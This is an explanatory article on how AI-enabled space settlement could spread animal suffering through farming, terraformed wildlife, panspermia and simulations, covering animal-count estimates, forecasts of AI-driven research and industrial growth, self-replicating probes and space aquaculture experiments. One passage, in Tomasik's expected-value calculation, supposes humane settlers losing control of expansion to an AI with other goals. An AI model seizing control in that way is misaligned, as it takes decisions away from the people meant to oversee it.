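# Animal farming and wild-animal suffering in AI-enabled space settlement

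## The idea that settling space could multiply animal suffering

Space settlement means permanent habitation or large-scale use of places beyond Earth, by humans or machines. Nearly all writing about it concerns the people who would go. Since about 2011, a few writers have asked what would happen to animals, and some think settlement could cause more animal suffering than has ever occurred on Earth.

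A settled solar system might contain rotating habitats with fish tanks and trays of insect larvae, a warmed Mars with planted forests where deer, mice and beetles live, and computers simulating those forests for biologists or tourists. A settled galaxy might contain billions of such places. Settlement could spread animals and their suffering in four ways. Settlers might farm animals for food. They might put wildlife on terraformed planets (changed so that Earth-like life can live in the open) or in space habitats (large enclosed structures built for permanent living). They might carry microbes to lifeless worlds, either deliberately (called directed panspermia) or by accident, and over a very long time those microbes might evolve into animals. And they might simulate animals in enough detail that the simulated ones suffer too. Advanced AI could bring all of this about much sooner than human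 labour alone would.

### Sentience, wild-animal suffering and s-risk

The worry applies only to sentient beings, those that can have experiences that feel good or bad. In *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, the philosopher Gottlieb (2023) notes that someone may treasure a rock found in childhood, but nothing can go better or worse for the rock itself. He thinks nothing can go better or worse for microbes either, so seeding a planet with bacteria raises this worry only because they might evolve into sentient beings.

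Which animals are sentient is partly an open question. In *Animals and Longtermism*, the animal ethicists Horta and Rozas (2024) call the evidence for widespread animal sentience overwhelming. The claim is weaker for the smallest animals. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charities and funders, says there is a non-negligible chance that insects and shrimps are sentient. Gottlieb allows that even among sentient beings, a creature with a concept of itself or memories of past events might matter more than one without them.

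Wild-animal suffering covers the harms that animals undergo in the wild, such as hunger, disease, parasites, predation and early death. Early death is the largest of these harms because, as Horta and Rozas explain, only one offspring per parent reaches adulthood on average in a stable population. A pair of fish that spawns ten thousand eggs therefore leaves about two adults, and the rest die young, many from starvation or predation. Horta and Rozas infer that suffering predominates in many wild lives, though other writers dispute this.

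A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond all that has occurred on Earth so far. It differs from the risk of extinction because a civilisation could cause such suffering while flourishing and spreading, whereas one that died out instantly would suffer very little. Animals have lived on Earth for more than half a billion years, and a single terraformed Mars would need a similar length of time to match their past suffering. To cause suffering on the scale of an s-risk much sooner, settlers would have to fill a great many worlds with animals, or simulate animal lives on computers in larger numbers than any planet could feed.

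Gottlieb thinks the definition should require more than a large total of suffering. Almost every life contains some suffering, so any big enough population adds up to an astronomical amount, and he does not want a thriving galaxy to count as a catastrophe for that reason. He would reserve the word for futures in which lives are, on the whole, vastly worse than they would otherwise have been. The choice of definition matters for animals because a thousand habitats that each copied today's fish farming would multiply the total a thousandfold without making any fish's life worse than a farmed fish's life is now. Whether that meets Gottlieb's condition depends on whether the habitats are compared with Earth's fish farms or with a settlement that has no fish.

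### How many animals there are now

Nobody can measure suffering directly, so the usual stand-in is the number of animals. The figures for land animals are the most reliable because the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) counts them individually. According to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), 87.9 billion were slaughtered in 2024, most of them chickens. That was about 1.85% more than the year before, while the human population grew by 0.87%. Our World in Data also uses FAO figures in *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year*, but warns that they leave out the male chicks that the egg industry kills.

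The FAO records fish by weight, so their numbers have to be estimated. The Fishcount project does this by dividing tonnage by an estimated mean weight for each species, and its ranges are wide because fish vary a lot in size. Evidence on insect numbers is even more limited. Rethink Priorities relies on an unpublished estimate that covers only black soldier fly larvae and mealworms.

| Group | Killed each year | Range | Period | Source |
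|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmed land animals | 87.9 billion | none given | 2024 | Faunalytics |
| Farmed fish | 130 billion | 86–180 billion | 2022 | Fishcount |
| Farmed shrimps, prawns, crabs, crayfish and lobsters | 630 billion | 310–950 billion | 2022 | Fishcount |
| Farmed insects (two groups only) | 472 billion | 51 billion–2.6 trillion | about 2023 | Rethink Priorities |
| Wild-caught fish | no midpoint given | 1.1–2.2 trillion | average, 2000–2019 | Fishcount |
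| Wild-caught shrimps | 25 trillion | 4–55 trillion for the main species alone | about 2020 | Fishcount |

The farmed rows add up to about 1.3 trillion deaths a year at the midpoints, with a range from roughly half a trillion if every row is at its low end to nearly four trillion if every row is at its high end. Most of that spread comes from the insects. The Center for Biological Diversity, a conservation group critical of insect farming, puts the number of farmed insects at 1.9 trillion a year, which is four times the table's midpoint but still within its range. Rethink Priorities also expects insects to grow faster than any other group, about tenfold by 2033. The fish and crustacean figures are too low because Fishcount does not include animals that die during rearing.

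About half of wild-caught fish go into fishmeal and fish oil. A settlement without an ocean would have no wild catch, so of the human uses of animals in the table, farming could most easily move into space.

Counting deaths per year gives extra weight to animals with short lives. Rethink Priorities instead estimates the number of farmed animals alive at one moment, at about 10 billion broiler chickens, 223 billion fish, 230 billion shrimps and 38 billion insects, or some 500 billion in all. Far more animals live in the wild. Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, combined thousands of measurements from around 500 sites and estimated that the world's soils hold about 10<sup>19</sup> arthropods (insects, mites and their relatives), a figure that could be off by a factor of two. That is an average of nearly 70,000 per square metre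 of land, so seven or eight square kilometres would hold as many arthropods as all the farmed animals in Rethink Priorities' estimate.

About 95% of these soil animals are mites and springtails, and the research Rethink Priorities cites on invertebrate sentience covers crustaceans and insects, not mites. Still, the comparison is relevant to space settlement because a planted wilderness needs soil, and soil like Earth's could bring in far more animals than the settlement's farms. How much that matters depends almost entirely on whether very small animals feel anything.

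### Where the worry came from

Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, was the first to set out the idea at length, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011, revised until 2019). He estimated a roughly 70% chance that space colonisation would cause more suffering than it prevents. This is a personal guess that isn't based on a model. It also counts only suffering, not happiness, so a reader could accept it and still welcome settlement for the good lives it would create.

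Tomasik pairs each way settlers might reduce suffering with a way they might add to it. For wild animals, they might reduce it through what the philosopher David Pearce calls "cosmic rescue missions", probes sent to help suffering creatures on other planets. They might add to it by spreading life from Earth. Tomasik notes that no one has found suffering creatures elsewhere, that any that exist may not feel anything, and that environmentalists might want to leave them alone. Earth's animals, by contrast, are known to be sentient. More planets could probably support life than already have it, and a capsule of microbes is easier to send than a machine able to look after an ecosystem. Life on a planet's surface also captures only a tiny fraction of its star's energy, and a civilisation that captured much more could run vastly more computation. Unless almost none of that computation involved suffering,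 Tomasik expects total suffering to rise even if every rescue mission succeeded.

Tomasik grants in the essay that people may not much want to spread wildlife. He also thinks terraforming would take thousands of years and developing digital intelligence at most a few hundred, so machines with no use for a terraformed Mars may dominate the future. This shifts the concern from suffering in forests to suffering in simulations more than it removes it.

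Tomasik also considers that if humanity stayed at home, another civilisation might fill the same space. In an illustrative calculation, settlement by humane people does half as much harm as settlement by aliens, with values of −0.5 and −1. There is also an even chance that humane people lose control of the process, to ruthless competitors or to an AI with other goals, and that the result is then as bad as alien settlement. Earth-led settlement therefore has an expected value of (0.5 × −1) + (0.5 × −0.5) = −0.75. If aliens would otherwise settle the space with probability *P*, staying at home has an expected value of −*P*. Settling is the lesser harm only if *P* is above 0.75, and Tomasik doubts that anyone can be so confident about aliens. Other inputs would reverse the answer, which is a main reason he remains unsure whether settlement would be good or bad overall.

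In practice, he does not recommend trying to stop space settlement. He expects someone to go ahead anyway, and he thinks people who care about suffering would achieve more by accepting expansion in exchange for safeguards, such as not spreading wildlife and not running simulations that suffer.

Tomasik (2014) then wrote a separate essay about animals, based on an unfinished conference paper, that covers terraforming, directed panspermia and virtual wildlife. Theologians ask why a good God would create so much cruelty in nature, and he suggests that people who plan new ecosystems should ask themselves the same question.

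Academic philosophers took up the subject later. Gary O'Brien's 2021 paper on directed panspermia and wild-animal suffering, in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, was among the first in a scholarly journal. Horta and Rozas cite it for the claim that any world with life would have finite resources and natural selection. On Earth, these conditions favour animals that have many young, nearly all of which die.

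Horta and Rozas address longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future should be a priority. They point out that it rests on two premises, that we can affect the long term and that what happens then is very important. Neither is limited to any species, though popular accounts often take longtermism to be about humanity's future. Anyone who accepts both premises and still leaves animals out needs a further reason. One possible reason is that animals' interests count for nothing, which Horta and Rozas regard as a radical position that few arguments support. Another is that the long-term future will hold no great harm for animals. Against this they cite the growth of farming, which could do enormous cumulative damage just by continuing, and the possible spread of wildlife beyond Earth.

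An optimist might answer that our descendants will have better technology and better morals, and so will have no need or wish to harm animals. Horta and Rozas reply that technology can serve people at animals' expense, and that indifference can cause harm that nobody intends. They add that moral progress depends on people promoting concern for animals, so citing future progress as a reason not to act now is self-defeating. This is a good reply to complacency, but it gives little indication of how likely the harm is. Horta and Rozas call the risks nontrivial without estimating them, and rest their argument on the possible scale of the harm. That is enough to show that longtermists cannot exclude animals by definition, but it doesn't settle how much effort the problem deserves.

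### Why the usual picture leaves animals out

Gottlieb describes the popular image of space settlement as spinning cities, lush terraformed planets and near-utopian societies. When animals appear in it, Tomasik noted, they are helpers for people, a way of spreading life, or part of the scenery, and their feelings are "almost always ignored".

Critics of space settlement also tend to overlook animals. The political scientist Daniel Deudney, one of the best-known sceptics, names six ways that expansion into space could lead to catastrophe. Gottlieb's summary of them includes wars, redirected asteroids and totalitarian rule, but does not mention animals. Gottlieb does think animal welfare matters, and he is hopeful about farming. He argues that raising chickens, pigs and cows in a colony would be so impractical that settlers would have good reason to perfect meat grown from cells. He does not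 discuss wildlife.

"How To Terraform Mars - WITH LASERS", a film by the animated science YouTube channel Kurzgesagt, presents seeding wildlife on a newly habitable Mars as one of the attractions. Within hours, when the film had about a million views, some viewers objected that it never considered what life would be like for those animals. One critic added that Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, had recommended almost $3 million for the studio to make videos on subjects that included humanity's long-run future, and had also funded research on the welfare of wild animals. The film therefore left out a problem that some people already knew about.

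The objectors proposed stocking the planet with only plants and microbes, or at worst herbivores. One of them opposed bringing any animals without a guarantee that every one would have a life worth living. Another commenter replied that no policy could pass such a test, and that anyone who applied it consistently could never act. That seems right as an objection to the guarantee, but it doesn't answer the more modest complaint. The film's makers could have raised the question in a sentence, and people can choose to settle a planet without bringing wild animals.

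How people think about nature probably explains part of the silence. In discussing climate change, Horta and Rozas remark that people thinking about wild animals tend to confuse species diversity with the number of individuals. Someone who thinks in terms of species will see a Mars with forests and herds as a gain, whatever happens to most of the young born there.

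## How advanced AI could make large-scale settlement possible

Filling even one new planet with animals would take far more industry than exists today. Transformative AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do most of the intellectual work humans do, and it could help build that industry. It might first speed up research and then run factories where robots do the work. Those factories could make rockets, robots and solar panels cheaply enough to use in space in large numbers. In the final step, a machine would land on an asteroid and build copies of itself from the rock. After that, the amount of cargo rockets can lift off Earth would no longer limit the size of a settlement.

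### From automated research to automated factories

Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a paper from the Oxford research institute Forethought, argues that AI research effort could grow much faster. It estimates that the computing power available for running AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and that efficiency gains were increasing the number of equally capable models that the same computing power could run tenfold a year. Together these trends would let the number of AI researchers grow 25-fold a year. This growth adds little to total research effort while AI does only a small share of the world's research. Once AI did as much research as all human researchers, total effort would grow almost as fast as AI's.

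Technological progress would speed up less than research effort, because the easiest discoveries come first and researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work. Accounting for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse find that a century of progress in a decade would take a 600-fold increase in research effort over those ten years, a little less than a doubling every year. Even in their conservative scenario, in which training runs have stopped growing and AI does not accelerate its own improvement, research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers.

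Research also needs laboratories, prototypes and time, which AI can't multiply so easily. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the requirement to 10,000-fold, and the conservative scenario still exceeds that by a factor of a thousand. But their allowance is an assumption about the average across all fields. Mathematics and software could advance quickly while engineers still spent years testing rocket engines and life-support systems. A decade that brought a century of progress on average might therefore bring much less in spaceflight.

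*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) argues that the next step, from research to industry, needs no new inventions. Binder, who works at the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, used US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Today, a shortage of workers limits how many factories are worth building. If robots did the work and factories made the robots, the economy could put its output back into more factories. Binder calculates that physical output would then double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. If the economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months. Ten doublings at that pace would take about 17 years and multiply output a thousandfold.

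Binder expects growth to start more slowly, with the whole economy taking several years to double for the first time, because it has few robots and few of the machine tools that make them. His tables also describe American factories, which have air, water and suppliers nearby, so the doubling times may not hold on the Moon. Others think growth on Earth could be even faster. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times of a week.

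### Self-replicating probes and a dismantled planet

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out how a civilisation with automated industry could spread to other galaxies. They wanted to sharpen the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens in such a large, old universe, by showing how easily aliens could have reached us. Using humanity as their test case, they assumed that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature and to automate any task that people can perform. Since living things copy themselves and some of them think, these assumptions allow for self-replicating machines and AI.

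Each probe would carry a replicator, a machine that builds copies of itself and other equipment from local materials. Armstrong and Sandberg give it a mass of 30 grams, arguing partly from the acorn, which can weigh as little as one gram and still grow into a huge solar-powered structure. As an upper limit they take 500 tonnes, from a cautious design of 1980. Fixed launchers such as electromagnetic guns would accelerate the probe, so it would need fuel only for braking. The fuel follows from the relativistic rocket equation, in which m<sub>0</sub> is the mass before braking and m<sub>1</sub> the mass after it:

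m<sub>0</sub> / m<sub>1</sub> = exp( artanh(v/c) / u )

Here v is the speed the probe must lose, c is the speed of light, and u is the exhaust speed as a fraction of c, about 0.084 for a fusion rocket. Stopping from 80% of light speed therefore takes a starting mass about 450,000 times the final mass, or nearly 14 tonnes for a 30-gram replicator.

Launching probes to hundreds of millions of galaxies would take a great deal of energy. Armstrong and Sandberg would get it from a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors orbiting the sun, built with material from Mercury. Mining would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet. A third of the sunlight would become usable power, and a tenth of that power would lift material into space. Half the material would become collectors, which would take five years to reach their orbits and then beam power back to speed up the mining.

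The process is fast because each five-year round multiplies the collector area several hundredfold, as a rough calculation with these inputs shows. At Mercury's distance, a square kilometre of collectors receives about 9 gigawatts, of which 0.3 gigawatts goes into lifting material. At 9 megajoules a kilogram, that lifts some 5 million tonnes in five years. Half of that material, spread at 3.9 kilograms per square metre, makes about 670 square kilometres of collectors. At this rate, six rounds are enough to surround the sun. Armstrong and Sandberg's full calculation gives just over 31 years, with most of Mercury dismantled in the last four.

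By the same rough estimate, cutting the lifting power tenfold would add only about three rounds, or 15 years. The length of each round matters far more. If machines needed 50 years instead of five to turn rock into working collectors, the job would take about three centuries.

The finished swarm could collect enough energy for the launches within hours. Armstrong and Sandberg assume it captures a third of the sun's output and the launchers waste half of that energy.

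| Braking rocket | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Probe mass with 30 g replicator | Galaxies in reach | Swarm time with 30 g replicators | Swarm time with 500 t replicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

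The six hours in the paper's title therefore depend on a tiny replicator that nobody knows how to build. Armstrong and Sandberg think the weakest parts of their design are the rockets' efficiency and the amount of dust between galaxies. At 99% of light speed a speck of dust can destroy a probe, so they would send 40 to each galaxy. The number needed rises exponentially with the density of dust, reaching hundreds of trillions at ten times the density they assume. Those problems hardly affect settlement of the solar system, where solar collectors built from Mercury could supply enough power for habitats, a warmed planet or vast numbers of computers.

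These calculations show that physics permits such machines, but not how long many AI engineers would take to build one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, says in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) that almost nobody has tried to work this out. It says people have thought hard about how capable AI might become, then assumed that it could build anything quickly. Epoch AI praises Armstrong and Sandberg's method, and points out that Konstantin Tsiolkovsky used similar reasoning in 1903 to show that rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. It admits that it chose successful examples, and that the method's record might look worse if the failures were visible.

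### Where AI and spaceflight stand in late 2026

AI already does much of the routine work of AI research. Binder wrote in August 2026 that researchers at the leading companies had largely stopped writing their own code, and that AI systems had begun to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. He still thought current systems were "not close to AGI", and his attempts to automate his own job had failed. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote, the length of tasks that AI can complete was doubling about every seven months. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put the figure at roughly four months in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).

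Researchers disagree over whether AI that improves AI would keep accelerating. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* explains that this depends on whether doubling the research effort at least doubles the quality of the algorithms. If it does, each generation of AI researchers produces a bigger improvement than the last until some other limit stops the acceleration; otherwise, the gains shrink. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of sustained acceleration at roughly even.

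Robot production is further behind. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, it doubles about every three years on average, and a shortage of precision gears limits output of humanoid robots to around 500,000 a year for now. That is about 30 times what factories make today, but well short of the tens of millions a year that Binder expects within a few years of transformative AI.

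In April 2026 NASA's Artemis II mission flew astronauts around the Moon, and Brookings' *Artemis II and the rapid rise of a global space economy* (2026) predicts permanent settlements there. Nobody has travelled to Mars. Space settlement depends heavily on Starship, the large reusable rocket that SpaceX is developing. According to Forethought's *Will we put data centers in space*, the prospects for orbital data centres depend on Starship cutting launch costs to about $100 a kilogram or less.

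### People first or probes first

Small groups of people might settle space before advanced AI transforms industry. They would bring their eating habits and ideas about nature, and later arrivals might inherit their institutions. Some people are hopeful that the first colonies might never start farming animals, because volunteers for Mars would probably be unusually keen on new technology, and such people seem more open to meat substitutes. Without surveys, that link is a guess, and people who like novel food may also be happy to eat insects.

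One commenter on that argument agreed with its conclusion but thought it focused on the wrong scenario. The commenter expected large-scale expansion to come after transformative AI and to use probes rather than people. A very large and technologically advanced political faction, able to act by force or with everyone's agreement, would send the probes, which would carry its plans and values. Most of humanity's descendants would then be digital minds, which run on computers and have no use for meat. The commenter added that even human bases on the Moon or Mars would be so short of water, room and labour that raising livestock would make little sense.

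This argument is more persuasive about who decides than about what follows. A crewed ship able to found a colony would weigh thousands of tonnes, by Armstrong and Sandberg's estimate, and a few early bases would matter little compared with probes bound for every star. But machines that arrive first could make animals later. Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight, describes a "Founder" probe, proposed by Hein and Baxter, that would print DNA from stored data, put it into stem cells and produce a new human colony. Equipment that could do this for people could presumably do it for chickens or deer. Storage would not be an obstacle, since a gram of DNA can hold about 9 × 10<sup>20</sup> bits, far more than the genomes of all known animals.

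Probes would also make the original plan unusually durable. If people settled one star after another, each colony could change its policy on animals, for better or worse. In Armstrong and Sandberg's proposal, probes instead go straight to distant targets, so only two or three generations of replicators separate the home civilisation from nearly every star it reaches. They expect this to make central control easier and leave little opportunity for values to drift. Whether the plan excluded animals or included wildlife, that choice would apply almost everywhere and could become a lock-in, a state of affairs that is very hard to reverse.

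The two routes could merge if early activity in space decides which faction sends the probes. CSET's *Shaping the U.S. Space Launch Market* reports that SpaceX carries out five of every six American launches. On a November 2026 Forethought podcast, the researcher Avi Parrack discussed how Starship could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity, and whether the country could use that lead to lock rivals out of space. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* describes a country that already has mines and factories in space and expands them while its rivals are busy competing on Earth. Even a modest lunar industry that kept no animals might therefore matter a great deal to them, because it could help decide who sends the probes.

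### Where the chain could break

In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill sees a reasonable chance that AI better than humans will not arrive within ten years, even after companies have increased their spending as far as they can. Progress would probably be slower after that, which would give humans more time to settle space before AI systems do.

Industry might also take much longer to develop than its enthusiasts expect. On the forecasting site Metaculus, will_aldred (2024) asked whether a Dyson swarm would be under construction five years after AGI. In late 2025, the combined forecast of 46 people was 0.3%. The group is small, and because the question covers only five years, the forecast is stronger evidence against a rapid start than against a swarm ever being possible.

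Governments could ban or delay settlement. Binder doubts that a ban on automated industry would last, because any country that allowed it would soon be much richer than its neighbours. A ban on space settlement may be easier to enforce for a while, since few organisations can launch anything large, but a rival with its own heavy rockets could end it.

Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a lack of interest would prevent space settlement only if every group able to expand shared it. Space enthusiasts, religious groups or dissidents fleeing a powerful government might all go if they had the resources, and settlement would require a shrinking share of the available energy. A government might also send "police probes" everywhere just to stop others from settling. These could sit unobtrusively in every galaxy within reach without bringing any animals.

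## Proposals and experiments for raising animals as food beyond Earth

Engineers have been planning how to feed people living beyond Earth since the 1970s. The early plans included pigs, chickens, rabbits and cattle, while recent work favours fish, shrimps and insects. Nobody has yet run an animal farm in space, and the farm that space agencies are preparing for the Moon is for crops.

### The livestock of the 1970s

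In *The Colonization of Space*, the physicist Gerard O'Neill (1974) proposed housing people in pairs of giant rotating cylinders, with smaller cylinders nearby for farming. He based his food estimates on field trials in the Philippines, where the agronomist Richard Bradfield had fed 72 people per hectare by growing several crops a year on the same land and giving the cuttings to livestock. O'Neill calculated that with a twelve-month growing season, a hectare could support 143 people, each getting 3,000 calories and 52 grams of usable protein a day, much of it from poultry and pork.

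A year later, a NASA summer study designed a settlement for about 10,000 people. Its appendix, *Agriculture*, lists a permanent stock of 26 fish, 6.2 chickens, 2.8 rabbits and about a seventh of a cow for each colonist, or some 260,000 fish, 62,000 chickens, 28,000 rabbits and more than 1,400 cattle in total. Each person's daily diet would include 40 grams each of trout, rabbit, beef and chicken, along with some egg and half a kilogram of milk. The planners said they had followed typical American tastes. They also assumed crop yields double the world record, with four harvests a year and no losses to weather, pests or disease.

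This diet contains 100 grams of protein a day, although the planners put the average need at 63. They noted that examining protein needs more closely could save a lot of land. In their plan, each colonist needs about 45 square metres of crops, more than half of it soybeans grown only for the animals. The animal foods supply about 700 calories and 53 grams of protein a day. The planners' figures suggest that extra wheat from about 8 square metres would replace all those calories and still leave 75 grams of protein in the diet. Settlers could then get enough food without livestock, but they would need another source of calcium and vitamin B12.

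*A Systems Design for a Prototype Space Colony*, a 1976 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposes raising goats, rabbits and chickens but no cattle. For every 1,000 people, it includes about 420 goats, 1,000 female rabbits with 3,500 young, 775 laying hens and 3,000 broiler chickens. It describes rabbits as the most likely choice for meat but notes that few Americans eat rabbit regularly, which may be why it also includes broilers.

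The best reason for keeping animals in such a cramped place is that they can eat what people can't. Heppenheimer (1977) designed a farm around this idea in *Colonies in Space*. Alfalfa yields plenty of protein but has too much fibre for people, whereas rabbits can live on it with a little salt. Goats would turn tomato vines and straw, plus some grain, into two quarts of milk a day for everyone. Hens would eat kitchen scraps and the remains of butchered rabbits, and a quarter of a million fish would feed on algae in ponds at the top of the farm. Heppenheimer rejected chickens and pigs as the main source of meat because, to grow quickly, they need food that people could eat. He thought beef cattle even more wasteful, but he expected a small herd to be popular and suggested keeping the smelly feedlot in the spokes of the wheel-shaped colony.

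The strength of this argument depends on what else settlers could do with the waste. *Life support* (2015), a post on an amateur blog, gives rough estimates of the food that a kilogram of farm waste could produce: 490 grams of edible insects, 290 grams of eggs, 140 grams of chicken or tilapia, or 90 grams of pork. That is a real gain for a small farm. But mushrooms also grow on straw, and Heppenheimer himself described a way to recycle waste without animals. Machines would heat it with oxygen at 100 times atmospheric pressure for an hour and a half, leaving sterile water, ammonia, phosphate ash and carbon dioxide, all of which crops can use. Animals could therefore provide some extra food, but the recycling system could work without them.

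### Why fish and insects have replaced cattle

An animal's feed conversion ratio is the kilograms of feed it eats per kilogram of weight it gains. The NASA planners listed the daily feed, growth and oxygen use of each kind of animal, and the ratios below follow from their figures.

| Animal | Feed per kg of growth | Share of the animal eaten | Feed per kg of food | Oxygen per kg of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
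| Beef cattle | 5.5 kg | 55% | 10 kg | 2.0 kg |
| Rabbits | 2.9 kg | 65% | 4.4 kg | 1.1 kg |
| Chickens | 2.3 kg | 60% | 3.8 kg | 2.0 kg |
| Fish | 1.3 kg | 35% | 3.6 kg | 0.5 kg |

Fish grow efficiently because they spend no energy keeping warm and little holding themselves up. People eat only about a third of a fish, though, so fish need almost as much feed per kilogram of food as chickens do. Cattle need more than twice as much feed as any of the others. They also breed slowly. According to Heppenheimer, a herd of cattle produces a fifth of its mass in meat each year, while chickens or rabbits can produce five times their initial weight.

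In a sealed settlement, plants must replace all the oxygen that anything else uses. The NASA planners calculated that each colonist would breathe 686 grams of oxygen a day and that the colonist's share of the livestock would breathe 747 grams. Treating the waste would take another 2,476 grams, and the animals would produce more of that waste than the people. With the livestock, the plants would have to supply more than twice as much oxygen for breathing as the people alone would need.

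Drinking water matters less. The animals would drink nearly 4 litres a day per colonist, but about 165 litres would evaporate from the crops' leaves and soil, and the settlement would have to condense and reuse that anyway. Fish, however, need a large standing volume of water, which settlers must supply before the first harvest and then keep clean.

*Space Farm Electrical Requirements*, a study in the National Space Society's journal, estimates the electricity needed to feed a settlement of 100 people. Its worst-case totals range from 1 kilowatt per person in a very early settlement to 117 kilowatts per person for well-developed food factories. At the upper end, the solar panels would cover several times the area of the farm. Moving fluids is the largest use of electricity in most of the scenarios.

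Small animals are also much easier to transport. Fish eggs weigh about a milligram each and could hatch after landing, whereas a calf needs a cow to carry it. Small animals suit small crews too. In NASA's plan one steer supplies 11 people, so a base of six would have to feed a whole animal for 16 months and then store most of the meat. It could instead kill a few fish each day.

### Protein for 100 settlers

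To see how much land animals would take, suppose 100 settlers each need 63.3 grams of protein a day, the average in NASA's plan, and get all 6.33 kilograms from a single food. At the plan's yields, a square metre of soybeans produces 20 grams of dried beans a day, 34% of which is protein, or 6.8 grams. The settlers would therefore need about 930 square metres of soybeans, a plot roughly 30 metres by 30.

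Now suppose they feed animals on equal weights of soybeans and sorghum, the plan's two main feed crops. Sorghum yields 83 grams per square metre a day, so producing a kilogram of the mixture every day takes 500/20 + 500/83, or about 31 square metres. The total crop area is then

area = 31 × 6.33 × F / (e × p)

where F is the feed conversion ratio, e is the share of the animal that people eat and p is the protein content of that share. For chicken, with F = 1.8, e = 0.60 and p = 0.22, this gives about 2,700 square metres.

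| Food | F | e | p | Crop area | Animals killed each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soybeans | – | – | 34% | 930 m² | none |
| Crickets | 1.7 | 80% | 20% | 2,100 m² | 29 million |
| Chicken | 1.8 | 60% | 22% | 2,700 m² | 6,700 |
| Tilapia | 1.6 | 35% | 21.5% | 4,200 m² | 51,000 |

The values of e and p for chicken and fish come from NASA's plan, where the fish was trout. The cricket figures and the three feed ratios are assumptions typical of efficient farms on Earth. The last column is based on assumed weights of 2.6 kilograms for a chicken, 600 grams for a tilapia and half a gram for a cricket.

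Soy needs by far the least land, and lower crop yields would not change this because they would enlarge every plot in the same proportion. *A Systems Design for a Prototype Space Colony* gives a slightly lower yield for soy, 6 grams of protein per square metre a day, which would raise the area needed to about 1,050 square metres. Its figure for alfalfa-fed rabbits is 4 grams, so a colony would need 50% more land to get its protein from rabbits than from soy.

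The ranking of the animals is much less certain. Tilapia comes last only because the settlers eat the fillets and throw away the rest. If they ground up whole fish, which are about 15% protein, tilapia would need half the area, the same as crickets. Crickets might need far less cropland if they grew well on stalks and leaves. Choosing crickets over chickens would save about a fifth of the land but kill more than 4,000 times as many animals. Crickets may therefore be the worst choice for anyone who thinks they can suffer, even though they use the least land.

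If the tilapia took six months to grow, about 26,000 would be alive at any time, weighing nearly 8 tonnes together. Even at a high density of 50 kilograms of fish per cubic metre, they would also need over 150 tonnes of water. The simplest way to reduce the mass of water is to crowd the fish further.

### What researchers have tested

Animals have flown in space for decades, mostly as laboratory subjects. In 1994 medaka, small Japanese fish, mated aboard the space shuttle *Columbia*, and some of their eggs hatched in orbit. Birds have had more trouble. Quail chicks that hatched on the space station Mir in 1990 could not hold themselves still enough to feed. In 2024 zebrafish lived for about six weeks in a small sealed aquarium on China's Tiangong station, where they sometimes swam upside down. The Chinese lander Chang'e 4 took fruit fly eggs to the Moon in 2019, along with cotton and potato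 seeds. A cotton seed sprouted, but the canister froze during the first lunar night, and the team did not report that any flies hatched.

The most developed project aimed at food is Lunar Hatch, which the French ocean research institute Ifremer began in 2019 with support from the French space agency. Its researchers plan to fertilise sea bass eggs on Earth and have them hatch on arrival at a lunar base. They can time the hatching by cooling the water. According to Ifremer's *Fish on the menu at the future moon base?*, the eggs take around a hundred hours to develop at 14°C and about twice as long at 10°C, and a trip to the Moon takes three or four days.

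The team has tested one hazard of the journey at a time. It first shook the eggs of sea bass and meagre, another farmed fish, as hard as the standard test for a Soyuz rocket requires, and found no significant change in how many hatched. *Embryogenesis of an aquaculture fish (Dicentrarchus labrax) under simulated altered gravity* describes a second round of tests, on sea bass eggs. Some spent 10 minutes at five times Earth's gravity, to imitate a launch, and others spent 39 hours in a machine that keeps turning them in random directions, to imitate weightlessness. Neither treatment affected the hatching rate.

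In *Effects of neutron exposure on the embryonic development of European sea bass*, Przybyla, Babut and colleagues (2025) used a particle accelerator to expose eggs to neutrons, which cosmic rays produce when they strike a spacecraft. One group received a total of 0.57 milligrays, to represent conditions on the International Space Station, and another 12 milligrays, to represent a lunar mission. The radiation did not reduce hatching, and the larvae's tissues looked normal under the microscope, but their DNA showed damage. The team says that only longer studies can establish whether the fish would be suitable as food.

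These results remove an early objection, that the eggs might not survive the trip. They don't show that sea bass can grow up in lunar gravity, a sixth of Earth's, or produce healthy young for several generations. In 2025 the eggs had not yet been launched. For *Sea bass in space*, Willsher (2025) visited the tank in southern France that held the fish whose offspring were to go first. The eventual farm would use water from lunar ice, grow algae on the fish's waste and raise invertebrates that turn the waste back into feed. SalmonBusiness' *Forget Canada* says the farm is meant to supply astronauts with protein for four to five months. The invertebrates would be farmed animals too, though descriptions of the project tend to treat them as part of the recycling system.

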